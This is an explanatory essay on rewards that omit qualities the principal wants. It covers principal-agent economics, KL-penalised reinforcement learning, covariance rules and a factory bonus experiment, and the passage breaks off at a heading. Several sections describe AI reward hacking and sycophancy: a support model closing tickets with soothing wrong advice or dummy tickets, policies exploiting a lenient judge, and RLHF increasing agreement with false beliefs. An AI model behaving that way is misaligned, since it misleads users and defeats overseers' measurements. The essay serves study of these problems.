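# Rewards That Leave Out a Quality, and What Happens to the Output

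## What it means for a reward to leave out a quality

A reward leaves out a quality when it depends on some aspects of a piece of work but not on another that the person who ordered the work also wants. For example, a translation agency might want translations that are accurate and read well but pay its translators by the word, so that the fee depends only on length. Similarly, a software company might train a language model to answer customers by scoring each reply 1 if the support ticket closes and 0 if it stays open. The company also wants customers to get correct advice, but the score doesn't depend on that.

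The same terms describe both cases. The *principal* is the employer, designer or user on whose behalf the agent works. The *reward* is the score or payment that the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase, here the fee per word or the 1 for a closed ticket. A *measured dimension* is an aspect of the output that the reward counts, here words or closed tickets. An *omitted quality* is an aspect that the principal wants but the reward does not count, such as the accuracy of the translation or of the advice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses *principal* in this sense for AI systems whose reward covers only some of the attributes the principal cares about.

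People who set rewards often leave things out knowingly, because some qualities are harder to measure than others. A computer can count closed support tickets automatically, but checking the advice takes someone who knows the product. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such rewards to contracts between people, which are routinely incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers can measure advertising revenue easily, content diversity with some effort, and the community's well-being hardly at all.

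### How training follows a reward

Reinforcement learning, the method in the support example, repeats a short cycle. The trained system is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy produces several replies to a customer's message, a program scores each reply, and the training algorithm then changes the model so that the replies that scored well become more probable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of training on *verifiable rewards*, which an automatic check computes, for instance by matching an answer or running tests. They give the formula of one common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each reply with the other replies to the same message:

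$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, $G$ is the number of replies, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ determines whether training raises or lowers that reply's probability, and how strongly. Suppose the model writes four replies and two close the ticket. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two successful replies get about +1 and the two failures about −1. If one successful reply solved the customer's problem and the other wrongly said that nothing could be done, both still get about +1. If all four replies close the ticket, every $A_i$ is zero, however much the replies differ in accuracy. Such training can still change accuracy, but only because accurate replies happen to close tickets more or less often than inaccurate ones.

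The *starting model* is the policy as it stood before the reinforcement learning in question began, usually a language model that already writes fluent and mostly sensible replies. Many developers hold the policy near that model with a *KL penalty*, a term that charges the policy for moving away. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective for rewards learned from human ratings in a form that would serve equally for a count of tickets:

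$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The customer's message is $x$, the reply is $y$, the policy is $\pi$, the starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from that model. A smaller $\beta$ leaves room for more *optimisation pressure*, meaning the distance that the reward has moved behaviour from its starting point. The KL penalty is the only term here that directly affects an omitted quality, and it penalises moves towards more accurate replies as well as moves towards less accurate ones.

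### Three claims about the omitted quality

People who warn that a narrow reward is bad for whatever it leaves out may be making any of three claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the support model's replies contained correct advice before it was trained on closed tickets. The first claim is that training lowers this figure, say to 65 per cent, and only this is degradation. The second is that the figure stays at 80 per cent while the model closes twice as many tickets, so the measured quality improves and the omitted one does not. The third is that the figure ends up lower than it would have been under a reward that also scored the advice. If that reward would have brought it to 95 per cent, this complaint can be fair even if accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent.

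Some of the technical literature also uses the starting level to define reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with a reward that correlates with what the principal wants as long as the policy behaves as it did at the start. It uses the term *reward hacking* when optimising that reward leaves the principal with less than the starting policy delivered. Mediocre output that is no worse than before need not count. Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" when the true reward (a hypothetical score for everything the designer intended) stalls while the computed reward rises, and "divergence" when the true reward declines. The decline can start from a peak halfway through training, so a run that diverges may still finish above its starting level.

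These definitions concern the total of what the principal wants, and a single omitted quality can fall while the total holds. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, its reward rises from 1 to 2. The kitchen is now dirty, but the owner still has two clean rooms. No change that raises this reward can leave the owner worse off overall. That is no longer true if the reward counts only the attic, because the robot can then raise its reward by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. So the principal would sometimes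 gladly accept a decline in an omitted quality, just as an agency that needs a rough draft by noon may not mind clumsy sentences.

### Omission, wrong weights and faulty measurement

Besides omitting a quality, a reward can give it the wrong weight or rely on a faulty measurement. As a simplification, suppose the company wants $a \cdot m + b \cdot q$, where $m$ is the number of tickets closed, $q$ is the accuracy of the advice, and $a$ and $b$ are how much each matters. A reward that omits accuracy is $a \cdot m$. A reward that gives accuracy too little weight is $a \cdot m + b' \cdot q$, with $b'$ above zero but smaller than $b$. A reward with a faulty measurement replaces $m$ with $\hat{m}$, the number of closures on the company's dashboard, which can differ from $m$. If the model can open dummy tickets and close them, $\hat{m}$ rises even though no customer has been served.

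*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates wrong weights with traffic. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which limits carbon emissions, but its reward gives acceleration too little weight. A controller still loses some reward for harsh acceleration, so it accelerates harshly only where the gain in commuting time is large enough. If the reward left acceleration out, the controller would lose nothing by accelerating harshly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an objective that ignores part of the environment as an implicit statement of indifference to it, and warns that an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way.

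The categories do not match neatly from paper to paper. Pan and colleagues have a category for rewards that use a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. They include in it a pandemic-response reward that leaves out political cost, which is simply an omission. They also describe a city that monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This is an omission too, because speed on the local streets is left out.

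The term "reward hacking" has also widened in meaning. Amodei and colleagues distinguished it from omission. They classed the toppled vase as a side effect, and the robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing mess as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues apply the term whenever optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that raise the reward while degrading what the designers wanted. In this broader sense, which is now the common one, any of the three faults can, but need not, lead to reward hacking. Omission and wrong weights lead to it when the loss in the neglected quality outweighs the gain in the others. Faulty measurement can produce a starker form, because the reward can rise without any gain even in the quality it was supposed to measure. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the language model acting as judge overrated stock openings. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the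 policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

One way to tell an omitted quality from a checking error is to ask whether the problem would go away if the reward's check of what it counts were perfect. Perfect detection of dummy tickets would fix the inflated dashboard, but a perfect word count would give the translator no new reason to revise a sentence. The test is harder to apply when the answer depends on what the designer meant to count. If a mathematics reward is meant to cover final answers, the soundness of the reasoning is an omitted quality. If it is meant to cover sound reasoning, then, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the checker makes an error when it accepts a right answer reached through flawed steps.

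### Kerr and Goodhart

Two statements of the idea date from 1975. One is Kerr's essay in the *Academy of Management Journal*, later revised as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995). Kerr argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and often do little else, and he blamed managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and for behaviour that is easy to see. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company gave "outstanding" staff a 5 per cent rise, "above average" staff 4 per cent, and even the grossly negligent 3 per cent, but anyone above that bottom grade with three absences or late arrivals in six months lost the whole rise, and the company got attendance. Kerr allowed that some employees will care about doing the job well anyway, and called their employer a "fortunate bystander". Boettger and Greer's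 *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently inconsistent reward may be deliberate. The other statement is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. A cleaner who uses more bleach has normally cleaned more, but once the robot is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, it pours bleach down the drain. Kerr was writing about neglected work and Goodhart about a broken correlation, but the two often describe the same event. The word count is still accurate after it becomes the basis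 of reward, but a high count is no longer good evidence of a good day's translating.

### What can show degradation

Kerr's story about the insurer is persuasive, but it can't show that the attendance rule made claims handling worse, because he gives no figure for the quality of that work before the rule or at a similar office without it. Any study that looks only at finished systems has the same weakness. If a model on the market closes tickets quickly and gives poor advice, its advice may have been poor before it was trained with any reward.

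A before-and-after comparison supplies the missing starting level, but it doesn't separate the reward's effect from other changes during training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Someone who saw only the second run's before and after scores would have attributed all 29.1 points to rewarding correctness, even though nearly three quarters of that gain also appeared with rewards that carried no information about correctness.

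Traits that no reward measures can drift in the same way. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the result, the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 under spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in the training algorithm's clipping step, which limits the size of updates and can amplify habits the model already had. Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open and include contamination (test problems the model had seen in earlier training) among the rival explanations.

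The score measured before training can be wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward runs and found that the format of the test prompts probably understated what the Qwen model could do at the start. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object on similar grounds that training should at least beat what a better prompt gets from the untrained model. An understated starting score inflates an apparent gain and, worse, would hide a fall in a quality the reward leaves out.

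The strongest evidence comes from comparing runs that differ only in the reward, with the same starting model, prompts and amount of training. The starting model has to match because it also affects the result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the model OLMo-2, saved at different stages of its original training, received the same outputs with the same random rewards and still came out differently. Each reward also needs more than one run. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The equivalent for paid workers is to assign them to pay schemes at random, since those who choose to be paid by the piece may differ from those who prefer a salary.

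The final results of two runs that differ only in their reward can show that the reward affected a quality, but not that the quality degraded during training. If the support model starts at 80 per cent accuracy and ends at 82 when the reward counts tickets, and at 95 when it also counts advice, the reward caused the 13-point difference, but accuracy rose in both runs. To show degradation, a researcher needs the starting level as well as both end points, and preferably some readings in between. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern in which the true reward rises with the computed one for a while and then falls as training continues, so an experiment that stops early may record only the rise.

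## When an unrewarded quality falls, holds or rises

Whether an unrewarded quality falls, holds or rises depends mostly on how it is connected to what the reward counts. A translator paid by the word may skip the final check to save time, which lowers accuracy. If she gets faster by learning the subject, she may also make fewer mistakes. Economists have had a model of this since 1991, and a short calculation gives the corresponding rule for a trained policy. Some papers on AI reach much more pessimistic conclusions, largely because they assume that the unrewarded quality always competes with what the reward counts.

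### A worker with two kinds of effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. One example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that when a job has several parts, pay for one of them also affects how the worker divides attention among them all.

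Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, reduce the model to two kinds of effort. The worker chooses effort on quantity, $e_1$, and effort on quality, $e_2$, to maximise pay minus the personal cost of working:

$$\max_{e_1,\,e_2}\; \gamma + \alpha e_1 - C(e_1, e_2)$$

Here $\gamma$ is fixed pay, $\alpha$ is the *piece rate* (pay per unit produced), and $C$ is the cost of effort to the worker. Pay doesn't depend on quality because the employer can't observe it. The cost is lowest at some positive level of effort on both quantity and quality, so a worker on a flat wage still produces something and takes some care. Hong and colleagues attribute this to concern for the employer and the boredom of doing nothing, though motives such as guilt and reciprocity could have the same effect. This unpaid level of care is the baseline for judging whether quality has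 degraded.

With a piece rate, the worker adds quantity effort until the next bit of it costs exactly $\alpha$. Nobody pays for quality effort, so the worker sets it wherever a little more or less would make no difference to the total cost. If more quantity effort shifts that point, quality effort shifts with it:

$$\frac{de_2}{de_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$C_{22}$ is the rate at which the cost of a bit more quality effort rises as the worker does more of it, and is always positive. $C_{12}$ is the effect of extra quantity effort on the cost of a bit more quality effort. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the two efforts are *substitutes*: doing more of one raises the cost of adding to the other, and quality falls. If it is negative, they are *complements*: doing more of one lowers the cost of adding to the other, and quality rises. Hong and colleagues assume that $C_{12}$ is positive, so they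 prove only the case where a higher piece rate increases quantity effort and reduces quality effort.

A numerical example covers the other cases too. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes in quantity and quality effort from their unpaid levels, and let the cost of making those changes be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

With a piece rate of 3, the worker's best choice is $x_1 = 3/(1-c^2)$ and $x_2 = -c\,x_1$.

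| $c$ | Change in quantity effort | Change in quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +4 | +2 |
| 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | +15.8 | −14.2 |

The piece rate is the same in every row, and quantity always goes up. The sign of $c$ determines whether quality rises, holds or falls.

A worker can gain by cutting quality even when nobody pays for the cut. At $c = 0.5$, a worker who kept up the old level of care would raise quantity effort by 3, earn 9 more and bear an extra cost of 4.5, for a gain of 4.5. Cutting quality effort by 2 lowers the cost of quantity effort, so the worker can raise quantity by 4 and earn 12 more at an extra cost of 6, for a gain of 6. The worker makes the cut because care has become more costly, not because of any dislike of quality.

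Lower quality effort does not necessarily make the employer worse off. At $c = 0.5$, quantity effort rises by 4 and quality effort falls by 2. Leaving wages aside, the employer loses only if a unit of quality effort is worth more than two units of quantity effort.

In this example quality falls by $c$ for each extra unit of quantity, whatever the piece rate, so even a small incentive does a little harm. Real jobs may be less regular. Someone on a slow production line might pay more attention when the pace picks up a little, but make mistakes when it picks up a lot. Effort on quantity and effort on quality would then be complements at low speed and substitutes at high speed, so a modest bonus could improve quality while a large one would damage it.

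Holmstrom and Milgrom work mainly with a special case, $c = 1$, in which the worker's cost depends only on total attention. Moving an hour from quality to quantity then adds nothing to the worker's cost, so even a tiny piece rate makes the worker move every hour that can be moved. From this case they show that a fixed wage can be the best contract, and that paying for one activity becomes less attractive as others competing for the same attention get harder to measure. This would explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw attention from the second. This advice is sensible if attention is the scarce resource, but the model assumes that all tasks compete for attention, so we can't use it to learn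 how often they do.

Hong and colleagues also show that a new bonus changes effort on both quantity and quality less if the worker already earns a piece rate, and their factory experiment later supported this. Their proof assumes that the cost of additional effort rises at an increasing rate, especially for quantity. In the quadratic example above, it rises at a constant rate, so the same bonus would have the same effect on all workers, whatever their existing piece rate.

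### The corresponding rule for a trained policy

A policy doesn't get tired or bored, but the KL penalty gives it something like a cost of effort. Let $\eta$ be $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, so that a higher $\eta$ means more optimisation pressure. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is then

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z_\eta}$$

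where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $Z_\eta$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\eta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others.

The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets the result by rearranging the definitions, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has much the same argument. For any policy $\pi$,

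$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log Z_\eta - \tfrac{1}{\eta}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi_\eta$ are identical, so $\pi_\eta$ is the unique best choice. Dymetman notes that physicists and control theorists already knew this formula when language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

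Two further results justify treating $\eta$ as pressure. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the policy's distance from the starting model never shrinks as $\eta$ rises. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), the policy is the starting model at $\eta = 0$, and as $\eta$ grows without limit, it produces only the highest-reward outputs among those the starting model could produce.

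Now let $q(y)$ be the omitted quality of output $y$. Raising $\eta$ slightly makes each output more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. The average of $q$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(q, r)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between quality and reward among the outputs the policy currently produces. It is positive if high-reward outputs tend to be good and negative if they tend to be poor. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the formula in this form. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a similar formula for the total change since the start of training. They find that training on human ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief when agreeable replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward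 replies.

Suppose a model writes summaries. The reward counts the key points covered but leaves out clarity, which is scored from 1 to 3. For a given document, the model writes one of three summaries. Summary A covers one point and B covers two, both with clarity 3. Summary C covers three points, with clarity 1. Before training on this reward, the model writes A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent.

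Mean clarity starts at 2.60 and falls as soon as training begins, because the covariance between reward and clarity is −0.52. The model writes C about 53 per cent of the time at $\eta = 1$ and about 80 per cent at $\eta = 2$, while mean clarity drops to 1.94 and then 1.40. The model shifts towards C because C scores highest, even though the reward never penalised clarity and the model could have covered two points clearly by writing B.

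The example now includes a summary D, which covers four points and has clarity 3. The starting model writes D once in a thousand attempts and A correspondingly less often.

| $\eta$ | Mean clarity with A, B and C | Mean clarity with D as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.87 |

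For a while D is too rare to matter. Past $\eta = 3$, probability shifts from C to D quickly enough for mean clarity to rise again, and it passes its starting level at about $\eta = 6.7$. Someone who measured clarity at only one point would conclude that the reward ruins it if that point were $\eta = 2$, or helps it if it were $\eta = 8$.

The same arithmetic can make a quality rise and then fall. If A, B and D have a clarity of 1 and C has a clarity of 3, mean clarity rises from 1.40 to 2.69 at $\eta = 3$, then falls to 1.13 at $\eta = 8$. Shapira and colleagues warn that even when correct replies earn more on average, a few rare sycophantic replies with extremely high rewards will dominate once the pressure is strong enough. A favourable covariance at the start therefore guarantees only that the first small step raises the quality.

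The rule is simpler for a pass-or-fail reward. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so training moves probability from failures to passes without changing the mix within either group. Suppose half of the support model's replies to a message close the ticket, and 70 per cent of those give correct advice, compared with 90 per cent of the replies that leave it open. Accuracy starts at 80 per cent and falls towards 70 as closures approach 100 per cent. If the two figures were swapped, accuracy would rise towards 90. If both were 80, it would stay at 80 however strongly training favoured closures. A developer can therefore forecast the change before training by sampling replies from the starting model and checking whether the ones that pass are better or worse than the ones that fail.

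That comparison has to be among replies to the same message, because training can change how the model replies but not which questions customers ask. Easy questions may produce both closed tickets and correct advice, so that closing and accuracy are correlated in the pooled data. Even then, if a soothing wrong answer closes a given ticket more often than an honest "I don't know", accuracy on that question falls. Shapira and colleagues therefore compute the covariance for each prompt and then average. They also point out that, other things equal, a yes-or-no behaviour can shift very little when the starting model almost always or almost never shows it, because there is little variation for the reward to act on.

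The calculations for the worker and the policy are the same if the starting model's outputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in quantity and quality, with a variance of 4/3 in each and a covariance of −2/3. The KL penalty for shifting the averages by $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then exactly the worker's cost with $c = 0.5$. A reward for quantity alone at $\eta = 3$ moves quantity by +4 and quality by −2, as the piece rate of 3 did. Quality falls here because the two are correlated at −0.5 in the starting model's outputs, whereas for the worker it fell because the efforts competed. But the starting model's habits may be a poor guide to what is possible. It rarely wrote D, although D covered the most points and no summary was clearer.

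Real training only approximates all this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the formula as "an idealized form" of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Shapira and colleagues say that practical algorithms come close to it if they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. One difficulty is that training can't directly reinforce an output it never draws. A program that draws eight summaries per document from the starting model will draw D for fewer than one document in a hundred. The algorithm can also add its own effects. Random rewards have no covariance with anything on average, so the formula predicts no change, yet Shao and colleagues found that they made a mathematics model reason in code far more often. The covariance is a good first guess at the direction of change but a less reliable guide to its size.

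### Optimising an incomplete reward to the end

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens in the long run if a robot keeps optimising an incomplete reward. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and the principal wants more of each one. Limited resources rule out some combinations, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the reward is as high as possible.

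Their first theorem is that every unrewarded attribute ends at its floor if the process settles. If one were still above its floor, the process would not have settled, because the robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. The principal's utility is the sum of the four attributes. In a slightly adapted version, no attribute can go below 0, the reward counts only the first two, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). Utility there is 16, and the squares already sum to 100, so raising one attribute requires lowering another. Suppose the robot raises the two rewarded attributes together and lowers the other two together. Utility rises to 20, its highest possible value, at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1,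 1). The robot stops at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is about 14.1.

The unrewarded attributes fall from the first step, but at first the principal is better off. The last part leaves the principal much worse off for little extra reward. Going from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the end raises the reward by about 1 per cent, from 14 to 14.14, and lowers utility from 16 to 14.14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with what they call *sensitivity*, the utility the principal gains per unit of resources spent on an attribute. Here an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start it is 0.5 for the rewarded attributes and about 0.07 for the others, so moving resources to the rewarded ones raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point every further move loses more utility than it gains.

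In this example the floor at 0 limits the damage. The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage can have no limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then, for any incomplete reward and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation takes the principal down to that level or below. The condition is also necessary, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

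Two simple cases show the effect of the condition. Suppose the principal values two attributes equally, and gaining one unit of the first always requires giving up one unit of the second. A robot rewarded for the first can take the second to minus a thousand without changing utility, because each loss is matched by an equal gain. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Now suppose each further unit of the first requires giving up twice as much of the second as the one before. After ten units, the robot has given up 1,023 units of the second for 10 of the first. Here the set of acceptable states is compact, and the loss can be of any size if the floor is low enough. Most real trade-offs are probably more like the second case, since the easy improvements usually come first. It is less clear that real floors are that low. Advice, for example, can hardly be worse than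 always wrong, although the consequences of wrong advice can be much worse.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact by making it hold every unrewarded attribute where it is. The reward then can't rise unless utility does. But from (1, 1, 7, 7) such a robot can do nothing, because the two 7s already use 98 of the 100 and the two 1s use the other 2. They also admit that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things alone.

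The other remedy is to keep updating the reward. The principal rewards whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, watches what happens, and changes the reward or stops the robot when the order changes. From (1, 1, 7, 7), this means rewarding the first two attributes and stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5). The guarantee assumes that the robot doesn't change the world faster than the principal can react, and that it lowers an unrewarded attribute only when doing so helps a rewarded one. Without the second assumption, a robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once.

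Combining the remedies gets the robot to the best state. The principal rewards one low attribute and one high one together, freezes the rest, and repeats. From (1, 1, 7, 7) the robot first reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), where utility is 18, and then (5, 5, 5, 5), where it is 20. But the principal must know the sensitivity of every attribute at every step, and principals often leave an attribute out because nobody can measure it.

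Both theorems also assume that the robot can always lower an unrewarded attribute without hurting the rewarded ones, and that doing so always frees some resources. These assumptions exclude complements. If a programmer needs tidy code to get the tests to pass, making the code messier frees no resources, so the argument that tidiness must end at its minimum doesn't apply.

### Is distortion inevitable?

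Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. They call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", and say it follows from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. More effort always improves a quality, with diminishing returns. The agent cares partly about its evaluation and partly about what the principal wants, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions. A quality that the evaluation covers gets weight from both, but an omitted quality gets weight only from what the principal wants. The paper proves that the agent gives each omitted quality no more effort than the ideal split would, and normally less.

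For example, suppose two qualities matter equally to the principal, but the evaluation covers only one. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent has 100 units of effort, and it cares equally about the evaluation and the principal's goals ($\lambda = 0.5$). If the evaluation gives the covered quality the same weight as the principal does, the agent spends 80 units on the covered quality and 20 on the omitted one. The ideal split is 50 and 50, so the principal gets about 5 per cent less total value than is possible.

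The proof is sound for this model, but it compares the outcome only with the ideal, not with how much effort the starting model put into the omitted quality. If the starting model had divided the budget 90 and 10, training would have doubled the effort on the omitted quality and still left it far below the ideal. So the proposition supports the complaint that a fuller reward would have done better, but it doesn't show that anything got worse. The example also suggests that an inevitable loss can be small.

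The axioms also make every quality a substitute for every other. The qualities share one effort budget, and the agent always uses all of it, because more effort always helps and has no downside until the budget runs out. Each unit of effort improves only one quality. Wang and Huang acknowledge that one kind of effort may serve several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, and they say that this reduces the distortion without removing it. That seems right when the output is compared with the ideal, as long as the overlap is imperfect, but an overlap can also make an unrewarded quality rise above its level in the starting model when it would otherwise have fallen.

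Their further results need some care. One is an index meant to predict whether a covered quality will get too much or too little effort. It predicts too little whenever the evaluation gives that quality less weight than the principal does. If the evaluation's weight on the covered quality in the example above falls from 1 to 0.9, the index predicts too little effort, but the quality gets about 78 units against an ideal of 50. The outcome depends on the covered quality's weight relative to the other quality's, and the evaluation gives the other quality no weight.

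Wang and Huang also consider agents with many tools. Each tool can go wrong by itself and in combination with others, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred. This worry about coverage is plausible, but Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, and their main proposition, which they cite for this, doesn't establish it.

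### Slack

All the pessimistic results involve an agent that has no unused capacity at the start or has none left by the end. Many agents start with some. A worker on a flat wage may have idle time, and a language model may be writing worse answers than it can. Such an agent can use this capacity to improve the measured quality without changing the omitted one.

Suppose the starting model in Wang and Huang's example used only 30 of its 100 units of effort, with 20 on the covered quality and 10 on the omitted one. Their formal model doesn't allow this, because its agent always uses all its effort. If training brings the starting model to their predicted split of 80 and 20, both qualities get more effort than before. Training might also increase the budget, for instance by getting the model to reason longer before it answers. A policy's slack can also consist of rare outputs like summary D,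 which covers more points than the model usually does and is as clear as A and B. Whether training finds these outputs depends on how rare they are and how much reward they earn.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unused resources delay the loss but don't prevent it. If the recommendation system starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) instead of (1, 1, 7, 7), the squares sum to 52, so 48 units are unused, and utility is 12. A robot that uses up the spare resources first goes to (5, 5, 5, 5), which raises utility to 20 and leaves the unrewarded attributes unchanged. An evaluator who stopped there would correctly report that the incomplete reward had done no harm so far. If the robot continues, it reaches the same end point as before, with both unrewarded attributes at 0 and utility at about 14.1. This time, though, the principal ends up better off than at the start, despite losing both attributes.

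## Factory workers offered a bonus for quantity

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a bonus for quantity lowers quality if effort spent on quantity takes away from effort spent on quality. Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on 126 factory workers at five firms that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices in Fujian, in south-east China. Between April 2009 and July 2012 they offered the workers a bonus for speed, while hired inspectors counted defects. This gave them 2,272 hourly records of a worker's output and defects.

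The jobs were simple. Workers packed wall clocks or GPS attachments, assembled alarm devices, wedged components into clock modules or twined metal threads for the modules. Each worked alone, and everyone in a session did the same task. At three of the firms (Wanlida, Shike and Hengli), 64 workers earned a fixed hourly wage. At the other two (Jiali and Heyu), 62 workers earned a piece rate, possibly with a small fixed part.

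### Why the inspections were secret

An employer can leave quality out of a bonus and still reward it in other ways. A worker has a reason to be careful if her supervisor sees her mistakes and may remember them when deciding whom to keep. If quality holds up, it could be because she cares about the work or because she is protecting her job. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had earlier tried a quantity bonus on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality.

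Hong and colleagues therefore picked tasks for which the factories checked at most 5 per cent of the output and kept no record of who had made the checked items. The workers knew that managers recorded how much each of them produced, but had no reason to think anyone could trace a badly packed clock to them. The inspectors examined everything the workers made, either in a separate space or when the workers were off duty. The managers kept the secret, and the workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Inspection began before anyone mentioned a bonus, so the study also has a baseline for quality.

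The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of possible mistakes. To make an alarm at Shike, a worker plugged a circuit wafer into a plastic shell, labelled the shell, brushed some items, folded an instruction sheet and boxed everything. If each step counts as one chance of a mistake, there are a hundred chances in twenty alarms. A defect rate of 2 per cent could then mean that two alarms in twenty, or 10 per cent, had a mistake.

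### Two letters

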